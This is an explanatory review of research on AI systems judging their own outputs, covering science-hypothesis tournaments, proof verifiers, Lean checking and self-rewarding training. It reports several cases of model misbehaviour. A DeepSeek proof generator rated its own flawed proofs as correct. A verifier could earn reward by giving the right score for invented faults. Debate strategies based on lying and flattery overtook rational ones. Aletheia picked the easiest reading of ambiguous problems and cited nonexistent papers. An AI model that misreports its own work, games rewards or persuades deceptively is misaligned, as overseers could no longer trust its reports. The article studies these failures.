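Seven biomedical experts wrote the 15 difficult goals and their own best guesses at solutions. In the tournament, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually rated above these guesses and above answers from models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Gemini was judging Gemini's work, so self-preference may have raised the ratings. But four separate judge models, two of them from OpenAI, all ranked Co-Scientist's output above that of three other models, so self-preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Co-Scientist had also spent many rounds adapting its hypotheses to a model judge, which may have helped it with other model judges too.

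### Ratings checked against known answers

Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to test whether higher-rated answers are more often right. They entered each question as a research goal, grouped the answers by rating in bands of 50 points, and found that accuracy rose with rating. Higher-ranked answers were also more accurate within each question, so the pattern doesn't come only from easy questions. Taking the top-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4%. This shows that the system can judge its own answers, though the test covered only questions with a single right answer.

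Another result from GPQA suggests that the judge may overvalue rewriting. An answer refined by the evolution agent finished first on 134 of 150 questions. On those 134 questions, the best refined answer was right 101 times (75.4%) and the best original answer 95 times (70.9%), a difference of only six questions. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points. Refined answers may have finished first so often partly because there were more of them in the tournament.

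For open-ended hypotheses, Gottweis and colleagues built a test from 200 biology preprints newer than the model's training data. The system had to arrive at a paper's hypothesis without being able to find the paper. They then used 600 ideas to check how well the review scores separated correct ideas from incorrect ones. With ordinary reviews, a correct idea outscored an incorrect one 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the meta-review agent guided the reviews, this rose to 59.7%, and the correlation between the review scores and the ideas' quality rose from 0.10 to 0.23.

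In the normal model, a judge with r = 0.23 picking from 100 ideas gains a little under 0.6 standard deviations, and one with r = 0.10 gains 0.25. These estimates are for the reviews, and the tournament may rank ideas more accurately. The guided reviews went mainly to ideas that already ranked high, where differences are harder to see. But if the 600 ideas came from many papers, some of the correlation may only reflect that some papers' hypotheses were easier to reach, which would not help in choosing among ideas for a single goal. The quality scores were also automatic.

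### What web search and debate add

Web search made the biggest difference to judgements of novelty. The reflection agent reviewed ideas from the published preprints, so the ideas should have scored low for novelty. Without search, the agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10, which means very likely novel on the system's scale. With search, the average fell to 2.38.

Gottweis and colleagues say that search prevents "seemingly novel but implausible hypotheses". They tested this on published ideas and treated all of them as correct, so the scores show that search stops the reviewer from passing old ideas as new, but not how many implausible ideas it catches.

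Search also raised the average correctness score for these ideas from 7.4 to 8.46, but the agent could find the papers themselves. On GPQA, the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose only from 64.3% to 65.1%. This makes sense, because a literature search can often show whether somebody has already proposed an idea but is much less useful for judging whether an untested idea is true.

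In about 2,000 matches between randomly chosen answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash was no more accurate with a simulated debate than with a simple comparison. But debate was more accurate when both answers had high ratings, which is where accuracy matters most in the tournament. It also nearly removed the model's tendency to favour whichever answer came second.

### Tournaments scored for persuasion or for truth

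A hypothesis might win a debate only because the arguments for it sound convincing. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared tournaments that rewarded persuasion with tournaments that rewarded truth. Two copies of a Qwen 2.5 model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A third copy, without access to the story, chose an answer. Each debater's prompt gave it a strategy, such as using data, flattering the opponent or lying.

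In the persuasion tournaments, a strategy's Elo rating rose when it won, whichever answer it defended. In the truth tournaments, two strategies formed a team and earned their rating by leading the judge to the right answer. After each of the 20 rounds, the weaker half of the strategies was eliminated and the model wrote variations on the rest.

Scoring strategies on persuasion worked better than one might expect. In one run, a strategy's persuasion rating correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, strategies scored on persuasion also had a smaller gap between accuracy on the tournament's questions and accuracy on new ones than strategies scored on truth did. The gaps differed most, by 13.9 percentage points, in a tournament with only three questions, where truth scoring could easily favour strategies that happened to suit those three. With 100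 questions, the gap was smaller under persuasion scoring by 0.6 and 3.2 points for two sizes of model, and smaller under truth scoring by 1.6 points for the third.

The correlation of 0.89 is inflated because it includes a family of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept bad. They also measured the judge's accuracy with the same strategy on both sides, so a skilful liar always faced an equally skilful liar. In another run, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion scores alone.

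Their debates were also easier to judge than Co-Scientist's, because one of the two answers was always right and the debaters could draw on a story that settled the question. When Co-Scientist compares two hypotheses, both may be wrong, and there may not yet be any evidence that could show an argument to be misleading.

### Blinded ratings by experts

The biomedical experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 of the 15 difficult goals, without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give an expected average of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals. Chance could therefore easily explain the result, and Gottweis and colleagues call for further studies. Co-Scientist also had the highest scores of the four for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

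In a larger evaluation, nine cancer and blood specialists mostly approved of 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. An oncologist had already removed the proposals that looked clinically implausible, which probably raised the scores. Both evaluations test the whole system. Neither shows whether the tournament ranks good hypotheses above bad ones, because the experts did not compare Co-Scientist's higher-ranked hypotheses with its lower-ranked ones. The experts also judged the ideas only on paper, as did the reviewers who preferred AI research proposals before anyone had run the experiments.

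### Leukaemia, liver fibrosis and bacteria

Laboratory tests provide a much stronger outside signal. But experts worked with Co-Scientist in all three tests and helped choose what to test, so the results reflect the system and the scientists together.

Oncologists selected five of the 30 top-ranked drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in culture, and the other two had little or no effect. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily pretreated patients. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells.

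KIRA6 had its half-maximal effect at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and at 180 in a control line of non-leukaemic cells, which is a promising margin. But two of the four leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar for the same effect, so a dose high enough for them would harm the control cells first. The system also proposed seven drug combinations. The drugs strengthened each other's effect in five of the combinations in one cell line, three in a second line, and only two in both.

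Experts chose three of the system's top-ranked drug targets for liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver). PsyPost identifies them as histone deacetylases, DNA methyltransferase 1 and bromodomain protein 4, proteins that help control which genes are active. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small liver-like cultures grown from human cells, without poisoning the cells.

In the bacterial study, researchers asked Co-Scientist a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. The question was how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread to so many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces use the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria, which matched the researchers' finding. Of the three studies, this comes closest to testing the ranking, because the hypothesis ranked first turned out to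 be right. But it is only one case, and the researchers knew the answer when they wrote the question, so their wording may have made the search easier.

### Criticism and the missing comparison

Outside scientists have questioned how new or useful these results are. Futurism quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics, who said the liver drugs were "all well established to be antifibrotic", and the pathologist Favia Dubyk, who said Google had given too little information about the leukaemia results to tell whether they could help. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) repeats the objection that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by the bacterial researchers' team, which contained a version of the winning hypothesis.

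The *Nature* paper partly answers Dubyk's complaint by reporting dose measurements for each cell line and the prompts the agents used. It still describes the liver targets as novel and still says Co-Scientist reached the bacterial hypothesis independently from minimal background information. If the objection about the 2023 paper is right, Co-Scientist extended a published idea, which can be useful but is a smaller achievement than the paper suggests. If O'Reilly is right, the novelty review missed earlier work even with web search, possibly because the system relies on open-access papers and can overlook work behind paywalls, a limitation Gottweis and colleagues list.

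Even if all these results are new, they don't show how much the tournament contributed. Measuring that would require testing high-ranked hypotheses alongside low-ranked or randomly chosen ones, which the laboratory work described here did not do. Four of the eight single drugs inhibited leukaemia cells, but this number is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have done so if the drugs had been picked at random, or by oncologists without Co-Scientist.

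Comparing high-ranked drugs with randomly chosen ones looks affordable, at least in cell cultures. If half of the high-ranked drugs worked and a quarter of the random ones did, testing about 60 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experts would have to leave the choice to the ranking, or choose from both groups without knowing which was which.

### Tournaments that learn from experiments

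Some newer systems combine the tournament with experimental results. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on AI research, where a program can run the experiments.

For each new goal, the system writes up to 21 ideas, ranks them by Elo rating on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, and develops the winner into a proposal. It then writes and runs the code, and records failed directions in a memory that guides later ideas.

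Three annotators with PhD-level training compared EvoScientist's ideas with those of an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, on 30 topics. For novelty, they preferred EvoScientist on 73% of the topics and AI Scientist-v2 on 17%. For feasibility, the split was 50% to 33%. When Lyu and colleagues removed the part of the memory that records failures, a model judge found the ideas less feasible than the full system's on 63% of topics and more feasible on 10%. Remembering past failures therefore seems to help, though the judge was again rating only written ideas. The researchers removed parts of the memory but not the tournament, so these comparisons can't show what the tournament added.

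The system in *CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) analyses biological data and has a model compare every eligible hypothesis with every other, using the evidence collected so far. When a result from an analysis or experiment passes review, it is added to this evidence, and the system can judge the same hypotheses again. A hypothesis can therefore lose its lead because of a measurement, which can't happen in a tournament that relies only on the model's existing knowledge.

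In a study of deaths from sepsis, the system first ranked 30 hypotheses about proteins and other molecules in single blood samples. A separate review of the work then led it to switch to 24 hypotheses about how patients' blood changed during their first week of illness. The change was sensible, but one study can't show how much more accurate the ratings become when the judge sees new observations.

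## Mathematical proofs checked by the model that wrote them

A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, whereas a biologist has to run an experiment to test a hypothesis about sepsis. Like an essay or a hypothesis, a proof has no reference answer, because most theorems have many acceptable proofs and a new one may look like none of the others. But each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, and experts who read closely usually agree on whether it does. Proofs therefore fall between questions with an answer key and ideas that only an experiment or a panel of readers can assess.

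One wrong step can invalidate a whole proof, and other readers can confirm the error once someone points it out. So finding a real error in one reading outweighs finding nothing in many others. Suppose a model notices a certain error in only one reading out of ten. A majority vote over 64 readings would almost always pass the proof, but if the readings are independent, the model has a 99.9% chance of noticing the error at least once.

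However, rejecting a proof whenever the model finds a fault in any one reading can rule out most sound proofs. If the model wrongly finds a fault in 5% of its readings of a sound proof, only about 4% of sound proofs will pass all 64 readings. The model therefore has to avoid inventing faults as well as find real ones.

### Training a verifier on experts' scores

Reinforcement learning on final answers has made models very good at competition problems that end in a number. But a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, and many theorems have no number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often called invalid proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious. Their team at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a model to judge proofs, then used its judgements to train a model that writes them.

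They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had an earlier model write and repeatedly rework its answers. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). A model called the verifier then learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score. If the experts gave s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was

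1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right low score for an invented reason. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's critiques, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average mark for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the same meta-verifier was used in training, the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier marks highly.

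### A generator that called its own flawed proofs correct

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's score as the reward for a generator, the model that writes the proofs. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could improve the proof when given the verifier's criticism. Earlier models had shown the same weakness on short reasoning tasks.

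Lack of skill is probably not the whole explanation, because the training procedure started each generator from the parameters of a trained verifier. A generator whose reward depends only on its proof also gains nothing from admitting a fault. Shao and colleagues changed this by having the generator write a self-assessment after each proof, with the reward

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × mark for the self-assessment.

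The verifier supplies the proof score, and meta-verification supplies the mark. The accuracy term is again 1 − |s′ − s|. An answer in the wrong format gets no reward. The table gives the highest reward the generator can get for each combination of proof and self-score.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-score 1 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
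| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof and nothing for hiding it. Repairing the flaw brings a much larger reward, so the training doesn't favor bad proofs just because they are easy to assess.

The formula does not reward the generator for expressing the right amount of doubt. Suppose the generator assigns its proof a 60% chance of being sound and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. Its expected accuracy is 0.6 for a self-score of 1, 0.5 for a self-score of 0.5, and 0.4 for a self-score of 0. A self-score of 1 may therefore mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong, which is a good reason to get many assessments before trusting it.

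### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. In later rounds, the verifier instead wrote many critiques of each new proof. Whenever a critique reported a fault, the model checked the critique several times, and it counted only if most checks confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score that any critique had given it, if enough confirmed critiques agreed on that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

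This procedure lets a rare but confirmed objection outweigh many approvals. It works if confirming a fault is easier than finding one, which seems plausible because the checker can use the critique to see where to look. In the last two rounds, labels produced this way replaced human labels entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that they agreed well with experts' judgements. But if the verifier never notices a fault, the flawed proof gets a perfect label, and the next verifier may learn to accept similar proofs.

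### Which results the experts graded

Shao and colleagues tested revision on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. For each problem, the model started 32 separate proofs and revised each one until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. The average score rose with the number of attempts. The proof the model scored highest also did much better than the average proof, so the model could identify its better proofs as well as improve them through revision.

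However, DeepSeek's own verifier gave all of these scores, by majority vote over 32 critiques. The generator was trained to write proofs that this verifier would score highly and to predict its verdicts. Its success on this test is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians would also prefer the later proofs. The same objection applies to the results on 91 in-house problems, where the verifier scored the model above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

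Mathematicians did grade the competition results, for which the model ran a much larger search. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. In every round, it took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its critiques, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote one new proof from each pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. A single model did all the writing and judging, so it received no outside feedback during the search. It had learned to judge partly from proofs that experts had scored for its training.

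On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, the model solved 11 of 12 problems completely and the other with minor errors. It scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. It also solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. Its proofs for the problems it solved passed all 64 checks, and when it failed, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. Its judgments were therefore accurate even among the highest-scoring proofs.

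These results are good evidence that a model can learn to judge its own proofs, but they don't show how much the judging added. Experts graded only the proofs that the search ranked first, not a random sample of the others. The Putnam problems had also been public for almost a year, so the model may have seen some of the solutions.

### Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser

A competition problem has a fairly short solution that uses standard theorems, but a research problem may need results from obscure papers, and sometimes nobody knows whether a solution exists. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system that Google DeepMind built for research problems. Its generator writes a proof in ordinary language, its verifier looks for flaws, and its reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves the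 proof or the attempts run out. All three parts use Gemini models.

Aletheia's design came from the observation that a model found flaws it had missed while writing when its earlier reasoning was left out of the checking step. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. The second explanation fits the college-essay experiment, where a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 was the better judge.

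On 30 olympiad-level problems, experts gave Aletheia 93% of the available marks. The same underlying model without the three-part structure scored lower, even with more computation. Aletheia also returns no answer when it can't find a proof its verifier accepts. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were right. A mathematician who has to read every answer may well prefer such a system to one that always answers.

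Aletheia can search the web, so it can draw on more than the model's existing knowledge. Without search, the model often cited papers that don't exist. After training in how to search, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they don't contain. In one answer about prime factors, it relied on a "classical result" that it attributed to a 1976 paper by Galambos, but the result isn't in that paper.

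### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, the team gave Aletheia all 700 problems the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 answers passed its verifier. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them, with these results.

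| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So more than two-thirds of the gradable proofs that the verifier approved were wrong. It was still useful as a filter, at best raising the share of correct answers from 9% (63 of 700) to about 30% (63 of 212). The mathematicians did not grade the answers it did not approve, and if some of those were correct, the true improvement was smaller.

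The 50 proofs based on unintended readings failed in a different way, because they were valid. When a problem was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, and its verifier accepted that reading. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a hard problem as the website stated it, but Erdős had misstated it in the original paper. A judge that checks each step against the written problem can't detect this unless it also has information about what Erdős intended.

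The experts took longer to find out whether a solution was new than to check that it was correct. Aletheia's count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they searched the literature and consulted colleagues, and Feng and colleagues later lowered it to four. A passing remark in a 1981 paper already answered one problem that had seemed open, though the paper's authors apparently didn't know they had solved it. The experts thought that none of the four solutions would make a research paper by itself.

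### Ten unpublished lemmas

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten statements from their own research whose proofs they had not yet published. Most were lemmas (intermediate results used to prove larger ones). The challenge, called FirstProof, gave AI developers about a week to prove them. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two newer versions of Aletheia on all ten problems. Both versions answered the same six and returned nothing for the other four.

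A majority of experts accepted at least one proof for each of the six problems, although only five of seven accepted the proof of Problem 8. This result looks stronger than it is because the team used its own expertise to choose the better of two proofs for each problem. Across both runs, experts accepted nine of the 12 proofs. That is still far better than in the Erdős study, where most of the answers the verifier approved were wrong, but the two studies used different models and problems.

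*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers left the grading to others. Google's team therefore recruited the experts itself, and some of them had ties to the company. OpenAI tried the same problems with an unreleased model and some human guidance. Experts judged about five of its solutions correct, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

One of Aletheia's rejected proofs shows how an error can remain after repeated checks. The proof assumed that a space's Euler characteristic (a number that summarises its shape) must be even if the space has a symmetry that moves every point and undoes itself when applied twice. This step requires the assumption that the space is finite in a certain sense, which the proof didn't include. Aletheia's verifier approved the argument. Gemini then checked it, judged it fixable and produced a revised version,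 which still failed.

A model from another company might not have done better. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting the same proof, because counterexamples are scarce online and were missing from the model's own knowledge.

### QED's stricter verifier

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, report much better results from a system that checks proofs in a fixed order. QED's verifier receives only the problem and the finished proof. It first compares the theorem in the proof with the original problem, word by word, to catch the kind of substitution that produced many of Aletheia's unintended answers. It also looks up every cited source to confirm that it contains the result and that the result applies. The verifier reads a proof line by line only if the proof passes these checks.

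The system also makes the writer's mistakes easier to find. Models tended to write out the routine steps in detail and pass over the hard ones with phrases like "it is straightforward to verify". QED therefore requires the writer to mark each difficult new step and explain it fully, and the verifier checks that every such step is marked.

Seven experts or expert groups contributed 18 research projects, including some well-known open problems, and QED solved five. In the runs where GPT-5.5 checked the proofs, it accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and the experts upheld all 17.

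Getting all 17 right is impressive, but 17 proofs are too few to establish a very low error rate. If 16% of the verifier's acceptances were wrong in the long run, it would still get 17 right in a row about 5% of the time. The proofs presumably came from only a few projects, so they are not 17 independent tests. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were sound. This matters because a verifier can avoid false acceptances by rejecting nearly everything, which is acceptable if the generator can keep trying but wasteful if the generator rarely finds a good proof.

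GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged these candidates, so the result is evidence that a model can reliably judge its own work. But in An and colleagues' earliest attempts, a single model also did both, in separate calls, and often missed subtle flaws, so a fresh conversation was not enough. The ordered checks, access to sources and better models may all have helped, but nobody has measured their separate effects on the verifier's accuracy. The source checks also provide an outside signal, so the model wasn't relying only on its own judgment.

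### Lean as an outside signal

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. The result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment, so it is an outside signal even if the model wrote the code. The check is also stronger than testing a computer program, because tests try only some of the possible inputs.

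Some systems write proofs in Lean from the start. One of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, has solved long-standing open problems with a computer checking every proof, according to Aarhus University. Systems like Aletheia and QED write proofs in ordinary language instead, partly because mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into Lean. If a proof depends on untranslated theorems, Lean can't fully check it until someone translates those too.

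Lean also checks only the theorem in the code. If the code misstates the problem, a valid proof answers the wrong question, so Lean would have accepted Aletheia's 50 unintended answers just as Aletheia's own verifier did. A Lean proof also may not help people understand a result. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that after an AI system called Aristotle proved the problem in Lean, a mathematician wrote a separate explanation with ChatGPT's help because the code was hard to follow.

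Self-checking is most useful before a proof is checked in Lean. A model working on an open problem tries many approaches, most of which fail, and translating them all into Lean would take a lot of work. Reading a draft in ordinary language takes less work and can identify the step that needs repair. In the Erdős study, translating an answer to every problem would have required about 11 translations for each correct answer, compared with about 3.4 after Aletheia's filter.

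How strict the model should be depends on who or what checks the proof next. If an expert has to read every accepted proof, a false acceptance wastes the expert's scarce time, so a strict verifier like QED's makes sense. If Lean checks the proof next, a false acceptance wastes only the work of translating the proof into Lean. A false rejection can then do more harm, because a good proof that the model rejects never reaches Lean.

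A perfect checker can't make up for a lack of good ideas. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, AI systems must settle 68 open problems with proofs or disproofs in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

### From ten results to the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its model Astra had produced results on ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Lean confirmed all ten. By that account, the model had developed good arguments before Lean checked them, though OpenAI did not measure how much the model's self-checking helped.

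On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results without such code might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error, and the other two relied on its construction. A correct formalisation in Lean would have exposed the sign error before anyone could build on it. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day.

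On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version with separate checks.

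No person could have checked 17 million lines by reading them, and Claude's approval, however often repeated, would not have settled whether the proof was correct. Lean could settle it because people only had to confirm that the few lines stating the theorem were right. Alpöge had guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean could certify the finished proof, but Alpöge and Claude still had to decide which unfinished ideas were worth pursuing.

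## Training a model on its own verdicts

DeepSeek trained its verifier on mathematicians' scores before using it to train the generator. Most fields have no large stock of scored work, so researchers have also tried training models on the models' own verdicts. If this works, the model no longer has to write and judge a hundred answers to each new question, because it has already learned from its earlier selections.

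The simplest method is to sample several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and train the model to write it, as if a person had supplied it. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes two answers and makes the higher-scored one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning uses all the answers. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

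advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the advantages, so overrating every answer equally does no harm here. But scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same advantages as the first four scores. The method therefore responds to tiny differences, which may be noise, as strongly as to large ones.

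### Self-Rewarding Language Models

An early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers to requests and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. A model wrote the verdicts in those examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

For each new request, the model then wrote four answers and gave each one three scores out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO. The first of the paper's three iterations is the model trained only on the human data, so the model learned from its own scores in two rounds, on 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

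On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The average answer more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the win rate. In a blind comparison on 50 requests, the researchers themselves preferred the later models' answers by a growing margin. This supports GPT-4's verdicts, although people can favour long answers too.

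The model also became a better judge, mostly because of the human data. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after it learned from the judging examples, and to 81.7% after the two self-judged rounds. With only 541 test examples, the three-point gain from the self-judged rounds could be due to chance. The training also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to compare versions of the model saved during training so that the researchers could choose when to stop.

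Mathematics and reasoning improved least. From the first model to the third, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on the school math problems in GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes such methods as weak in mathematics, and instead has the model judge each step of a solution.

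In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to the newer Qwen3-8B without the human data, and the model did not improve. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 went from 52.4% to 51.3%. They were presenting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully. Qwen3-8B also started from a much higher level, so it had less to gain.

### How the gap varies with the model, the task and the round

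Song and colleagues measured how much models could learn from their own verdicts, using the generation-verification gap. They sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so they also calculated

relative gap = (accuracy after selection − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before),

averaged over questions. On mathematics problems, when the models wrote a justification before each score, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining. It grew roughly with the logarithm, so each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount. When one model judged another's answers, stronger judges increased the gap and stronger generators reduced it, presumably because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

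On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models learned to verify new facts before they could produce them. Perhaps a model passes through that stage quickly, so at any given time there are few facts it can verify but not produce.

A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, selection raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller models gained nothing. Checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet the smaller models couldn't do it reliably.

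Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models on the answers each had accepted, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's improvement came only from learning the required answer format.

Training also made the answers less varied. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They may have rejected rare correct answers and then learned not to write them. Losing variety would be a serious drawback in a search for ideas, where one excellent idea in a hundred may be enough.

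### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory that helps explain both the early gains and why they run out. It describes self-training as sharpening, which means concentrating probability on the answers the model already scores highest. Sharpening adds no information, but it can make knowledge the model rarely uses easier to reach.

Their analysis concentrates on a simple score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A model chooses one token at a time, so it can miss its most probable answer. Suppose an answer starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). A has two equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.30. B has one continuation with a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that always takes the most probable token starts with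 A and misses the most probable answer. Finding the most probable long answer can be extremely hard, even though calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, it results in

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the score is the log-probability and β is 1, training squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that repeats this kind of step, using the latest model to score the answers each time.

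Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, the first answer rises to 66% after one round and 98% after three. Accuracy almost doubles without any labels if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to under 2% if the second is right. In either case, further rounds change little because the model already gives the first answer almost every time.

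Sharpening therefore helps when the answers a model scores highest tend to be the best. This was often true in tests by Huang and colleagues. Phi-3.5-Mini gave its correct answers to mathematics problems noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat taking the most likely token at each step. Huang and colleagues then trained some of the models on the selected answers, and those models kept much of the benefit without sampling 50 answers each time.

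Training on the best sampled answer also requires what the theory calls coverage, meaning that high-scoring answers must be likely enough to appear among the samples. If the best answer has a probability of one in a million, a hundred samples will almost never include it. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can get around this limit by exploring unlikely answers. But the high-scoring answers it finds are useful only if the scores are a good guide to quality.

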